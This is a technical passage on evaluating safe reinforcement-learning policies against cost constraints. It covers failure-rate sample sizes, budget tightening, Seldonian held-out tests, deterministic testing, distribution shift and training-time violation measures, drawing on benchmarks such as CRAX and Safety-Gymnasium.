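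A judge not used in training can reveal such errors. *ShallowDefend* warns that using a safety classifier as the reward brings its mistakes into training and ties the reward to the measure of success. GPT-4 served as a separate judge for RePO and found far more unsafe answers than the cost model had, though on different prompts. A separate judge offers less protection if developers repeatedly choose the model it rates best, or if it makes the same mistakes as the cost model. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4 and human evaluators ranked their models almost the same overall. That supports using GPT-4 to compare models, but doesn't show that it recognises each harmful answer.

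## Testing a policy against the evaluated constraint

Developers can test a finished policy against the constraint it will be judged by, even if they trained it on a different one. They run the policy for n independent episodes, score each episode against that constraint, and infer from the results how the policy would do in episodes they haven't run.

Suppose an episode counts as a failure if any step in it is unsafe. A policy with failure rate p completes n episodes without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. If none of the n test episodes fails, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 5 per cent takes 59 episodes without a failure. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000, or about 4,700 if one episode fails.

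To pass reliably, a policy has to be much safer than the limit requires. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.0005, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 episodes without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance, it could fail in no more than about one episode in 28,000.

Testing a limit on average cost usually takes fewer episodes. The policy from earlier has a cost of 0 in 90 per cent of episodes and 100 in the rest, so its mean cost is 10 and its standard deviation is 30. After 100 episodes, the standard error is 3. A typical test would put the mean below about 15 with 95 per cent confidence, well within the budget of 25.

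Tangri and Calliess showed that estimates of the tail are noisier than estimates of the mean, so they need more data. If episode costs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, estimates from 100 episodes have a standard error of 1 for the mean and 4.4 for the average of the worst tenth. Estimating that tail average as precisely as the mean takes 19 times as many episodes, and the worst hundredth takes 199 times as many. Very rare disasters can distort both estimates. If one episode in a thousand costs 10,000, those episodes add 10 to the mean, but a test of 100 episodes has a 90 per cent chance of containing none.

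Published tail estimates often rest on very little data. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) reports Safety-Gymnasium results as the average cost of the worst half of ten test episodes per training run. Each run therefore contributes five episodes, half as many as in Tetteh and Fleming's worst-tenth figures.

### Policies, training runs and single episodes

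Reports often blur three claims about a budget.

| Claim | Condition | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's average cost is within budget | E[C] ≤ 25 | single episodes over budget |
| Learning produces such a policy with high probability | P(E[C] ≤ 25) ≥ 1 − δ, over training runs | single episodes over budget, and occasional training runs that produce an unsafe policy |
| Every episode is within budget | P(C ≤ 25) = 1 | no episode over budget |

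Vignola and colleagues' guarantee of safety "throughout learning" is a version of the second claim, not the last. With high probability, every policy their algorithm uses during learning has an expected cost within the limit, but single episodes can still exceed it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a related trade-off in which limits on an expected value are less conservative but permit occasional violations, while high-probability limits protect better against bad outcomes.

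Benchmarks usually report the mean cost over several training runs, which is a weaker claim than any of these. If nine runs produce policies with an average cost of 15 and the tenth produces one that averages 100, the mean is 23.5. The algorithm appears to meet a budget of 25, but anyone who uses the tenth policy incurs four times that on average.

### Tightening the budget

If a policy fails the test, the developer can use the result to correct training:

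1. Train a policy with an internal budget b, starting at the judge's limit.
2. Run the policy for fresh episodes and measure the evaluated constraint.
3. Lower b if the policy fails, or raise it if the policy passes with a lot of room to spare.
4. Train again, and repeat until the policy passes without giving up too much reward.

Suppose at most 5 per cent of episodes may have a cost above 25. Training with b = 25 gives a policy that exceeds that cost in 12 per cent of episodes, and training with b = 10 gives one that exceeds it in 3 per cent. Linear interpolation between these results gives b = 13.3 as the next value to try.

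Researchers who apply reinforcement learning to chemical plants have automated this loop. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) replaces each limit g ≤ 0 on the state of the plant with g + b ≤ 0, where b is a margin called a backoff. The method simulates many episodes, measures how many satisfy the original limit, and adjusts the backoffs until that share reaches the target. Each constraint has its own backoff at each time step, so the procedure can tighten limits only where violations occur. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) recommends the smallest backoffs that meet the target, because large ones can leave no feasible policy. Each round of retraining takes a lot of computation, so *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) trains a first set of policies with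 different backoffs and then chooses the next backoffs to try by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far.

The method works best when training follows its budget closely. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35 in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots. PPO-Lagrangian's cost adapted to the budget on every task. Lowering the budget by 10 lost much more reward than raising it by 10 gained, so tightening it unnecessarily can greatly reduce reward.

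Tightening the training constraint a little would often be enough to meet the evaluated one. CRAX counts a result as safe if the mean undiscounted cost is below 25. The next table sorts its results for five constrained methods, each on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. PPOPID is PPO-Lagrangian with a controller that damps swings in λ, P3O raises a penalty while the cost is too high, and CRPO alternates between steps that raise reward and steps that cut cost.

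| Method | Safe | Unsafe, cost 25.0 to 26.7 | Unsafe, cost above 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| PPOPID | 19 | 5 | 0 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 | 4 | 3 |
| CRPO | 14 | 7 | 3 |

Of the 27 unsafe results, 20 are within 1.7 of the limit, and an internal budget of 23 would probably have brought most of them within it. Such near misses also make the safety scores misleading. CRAX rates PPO-Lagrangian safe in 96 per cent of cases and PPOPID in only 79 per cent, but PPOPID never exceeded the limit by more than 1.5. Even on the easiest tasks, the confidence intervals extend about 5 per cent either side of the mean, so a cost of 25.3 is hard to distinguish from 24.7.

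### When a lower budget does not help

Tightening relies on the evaluated cost falling as b falls. This approach can fail if the two constraints rank policies differently, as in the earlier example of two routes. Route A has a discounted cost of 0.22 and an episode cost of 40, while route B has a discounted cost of 4.90 and an episode cost of 5. If b limits discounted cost, lowering it below 4.90 makes the robot switch from route B, which is acceptable, to route A, which is not, so its episode cost rises. Once b is below 0.22, the robot has to stay at home some of the time. At b ≈ 0.14, it mixes route A with staying at home, as in the earlier example, and its average episode cost is 25, but it never takes route B.

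A similar failure occurs when the stand-in cost omits some harm, because the agent can still cause that harm with an internal budget of zero. Training can also fail to reduce the evaluated cost, as in Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tasks.

Developers can detect these problems by plotting the evaluated cost against b, with several training runs at each value. If the curve is flat or rises as b falls, they need to change the cost signal or how training adds it up.

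### Held-out safety tests

Repeated testing also biases the result towards a pass. Suppose every policy tested is slightly over the limit, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing it. After 20 rounds, the probability of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Using fresh episodes in every round doesn't prevent this if the developer stops at the first pass. Reusing one set of test layouts increases the bias, because the developer gradually picks settings that happen to suit those layouts.

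One correction is to divide the permitted error rate equally among the tests. With 20 policies and an overall error rate of 5 per cent, each test may be wrong only 0.25 per cent of the time. For a failure limit of 0.001, each policy then needs about 6,000 episodes without a failure instead of 3,000.

The alternative is to keep some data away from training and tuning altogether. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, built a general framework that can use such a test, later published in *Science* as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if

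P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the data, a is the learning algorithm, a(D) is the policy it returns, and g measures undesirable behaviour. In the running example, g would be the average episode cost minus 25. The probability is taken over the data, so the condition applies to the learning algorithm and not to each episode.

The tutorial UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* explains a basic version:

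1. Split the data into candidate data and safety data.
2. Use only the candidate data to choose a policy that should earn a high reward and pass the safety test.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on g from the safety data. Return the policy if the bound is at most zero, and otherwise report "No Solution Found".

The guarantee holds for any method of finding the candidate that doesn't use the safety data, so the whole tightening loop can serve as step 2. According to the tutorial, when reward and safety conflict, a candidate often looks safer on the data used to choose it than it is. The tutorial's admittedly crude remedy is to double the safety margin during step 2. HC-RLHF, the language-model method of Chittepu and colleagues, follows the same three steps.

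The bound in step 3 uses Student's t-distribution, which assumes that the sample mean is roughly normal. This assumption is reasonable for large samples of ordinary costs but risky when costs are very rare and very large. For a plain failure rate, the 3/n rule avoids the assumption.

If the candidate fails, trying another on the same safety data reintroduces the bias. The developer can collect new safety data for each attempt and allow an error of 2.5 per cent on the first, 1.25 per cent on the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5 per cent. *SNPL* (2025) chooses policies in a way that depends only weakly on any single data point. This limits how much the choice can overfit to chance patterns in the data, so the developer doesn't have to split the data or correct for every candidate.

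The guarantee is also easy to misread, because returning no policy counts as safe. If all of an algorithm's candidates are unsafe and 5 per cent of them pass the test, the algorithm satisfies the condition at δ = 0.05, yet every policy it releases is unsafe. *Conformal Policy Control* points out that a Seldonian algorithm also cannot regulate a policy that someone else has already trained. A held-out test can reject such a policy but can't make it safer.

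Thomas and colleagues tested their Seldonian algorithm on simulated insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. A policy set the dose before each meal, and the constraint was that a new policy must not increase dangerously low blood sugar on average. A standard algorithm often returned policies that increased it, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, so by the 3/n rule its rate of unsafe changes is below about 1.5 per cent. It could improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data.

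### Differences between training and test conditions

A policy can pass in training and fail in the test even when the constraint is the same, because other conditions have changed. For example, an agent in training chooses its actions partly at random to explore, but testers often switch the randomness off.

Testing a policy by always taking its most probable action can break a constraint that the policy meets by mixing actions. In the example with the option of staying at home, the robot meets its budget by taking route A in 62.5 per cent of episodes. If testers make it always take the more probable option, it takes route A every time, and its average cost rises from 25 to 40.

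Small random variations around an action can matter too. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, studied a simulated hybrid truck that must end each trip with its battery between 54.8 and 55.2 per cent full. They prove that

violation without randomness ≤ average violation with randomness + ½K × (total variance of the actions),

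where K limits how sharply the relation between actions and final charge can curve. As a simple illustration, let the final charge be 54 + u² per cent. If training picks u = 1 or u = −1 with equal probability, every trip ends at exactly 55. Without randomness the truck uses the average, u = 0, and ends at 54, outside the permitted band.

In experiments by Rownak and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian met the battery limit in 99.9 per cent of late training trips. They then tested each policy without randomness on 32 weightings of fuel use, emissions and wear. On one route that was not in the training set, an average of only 5.1 of PPO-Lagrangian's 32 solutions met the limit, compared with 26.7 for the researchers' own method. The new route may explain part of that drop, but that explanation does not apply to a highway route used in training, where PPO-Lagrangian averaged 25 of 32. Two of its ten training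 runs accounted for most of the failures there, with 6 and 2 solutions within the limit, although the random version had met the limit there more than 99.7 per cent of the time.

*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies when it is safe to switch from a random policy to a deterministic one. It treats the random policy as a deterministic one with added noise, and works out how much training data is needed for the policy to be feasible and optimal once the noise is removed. In practice, the easiest safeguard is to test the policy exactly as people will use it.

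Policies can also fail in new situations. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) compared eight algorithms for managing diabetes in a simulator. Policies that met their constraints in training often violated safety requirements on unseen patients. A filter that blocked actions predicted to have unsafe effects increased the time blood sugar stayed in the target range by 13 to 14 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

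New situations also affect the sample-size calculation. If 30 patients complete 100 safe days each, the test contains 3,000 days but only 30 independent patients. It can rule out harm to more than about 10 per cent of patients, but not harm to 5 per cent. The same applies to 3,000 episodes on 30 layouts.

Episode length also affects whether a policy meets a limit on episode cost. With a limit of 25, a robot that falls after 20 steps, all of them unsafe, passes with a cost of 20, while one that walks for 1,000 steps and is unsafe in 26 of them fails. Eckel and colleagues found a case of this kind with a one-legged hopping robot. Early in training, TRPO-Lagrangian had lower episode costs than an off-policy method, but its episodes were also much shorter. Testers can expose the problem by reporting cost per step and the share of episodes that end early, and by counting a fall as a failure if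 it would do damage. A time limit can also hide harm, because a test that stops after 200 steps doesn't cover a crowded hall that the robot would reach at step 400.

### Violations during training

If an agent learns in the real world, harm during training counts too. CRAX therefore measures cumulative violation, the average over training of

max(0, C(t) − d)/d,

where C(t) is the mean episode cost after t training steps and d is the budget. An algorithm with a cost of 75 for the first tenth of training and 20 afterwards scores 0.1 × 50/25 = 0.2. So does one with a constant cost of 30, although only the first ends up safe. Cumulative violation therefore complements the final test and can't replace it.

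Tomilin and colleagues compared four methods on the easiest level of each task. P3O learned fastest on average but had the highest cumulative violation on every task except one. On a task where a humanoid must obey a speed limit, P3O's average excess over the cost budget during training was larger than the budget itself, yet its final cost of 19.3 was within budget. PPO-Lagrangian and PPOPID also exceeded the budget during training on this task but met it at the end. FOCOPS stayed within budget throughout but barely learned to walk, with a reward of 228 compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. PPOPID violated the budget less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded it, which is the intended effect of its damping of λ. On two other tasks, no method ever exceeded the budget, but the final policy of ordinary PPO was also within it, so those tasks don't test safety at that level.

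Cumulative violation starts from an average episode cost, so ten scattered unsafe steps count the same as ten in a row. Eckel and colleagues propose a measure of consecutive violations, EMCC. For each batch of training episodes, the program divides each episode's longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length and keeps the highest value. It then averages these values over batches, using only the worst tenth of batches in their experiments.

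In a simple navigation task with 50-step episodes, CPO and WCSAC both had an average cost of 0.11 per step over training. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, which correspond to runs of about 10 and 25 unsafe steps. The difference is convincing because WCSAC scored worse even though the calculation favours it. EMCC uses the highest value in each batch, which tends to rise with the number of episodes, and CPO's batches contained ten episodes while WCSAC's contained only one. The same bias weakens the result for the hopping robot, where TRPO-Lagrangian appeared more dangerous than its off-policy rival, with an EMCC of 0.85 compared with 0.76.

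A low EMCC doesn't show that a policy meets its budget. On the same navigation task, TRPO-Lagrangian went straight through the forbidden area. Its EMCC of 0.19 was the lowest of the five algorithms in the last third of training, but its final cost was 9 against a limit of 5. EMCC is also divided by episode length, so 8 unsafe steps out of 10 score higher than 500 in a row out of 1,000. Where the duration of harm matters, the number of consecutive unsafe steps is more informative.

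### What a test report needs to state

A useful report might read: "We chose one policy before the test and ran it without random actions for 3,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, each in a new layout. Its mean undiscounted cost was 21.3, with a 95 per cent upper bound of 21.9. The worst tenth of episodes averaged 70, and 31 per cent of episodes exceeded 25. No episode ended early." This policy meets a budget of 25 on average, but not if the budget applies to the average of the worst tenth of episodes or to every episode.

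In the report, the developers should also define the cost signal and say whether it measures the harm itself or a stand-in. If they trained several policies, they should give the result of each training run and explain how they chose which policy to test. They should state the internal budget and discount factor separately from the limit used in the test, since software often applies them in different places.

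The same budget can be stricter in longer episodes. CRAX uses a budget of 25 for episodes of 200 to 2,000 steps. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, that allows 12.5 per cent of steps to be unsafe in the shortest episodes and 1.25 per cent in the longest.

In its main text, CRAX describes the reported costs as averages over 128 evaluation episodes, but in an appendix it describes them as sums from training episodes, in which the agent still explores. Because 20 results are so close to the limit, this difference could change which methods look safe.
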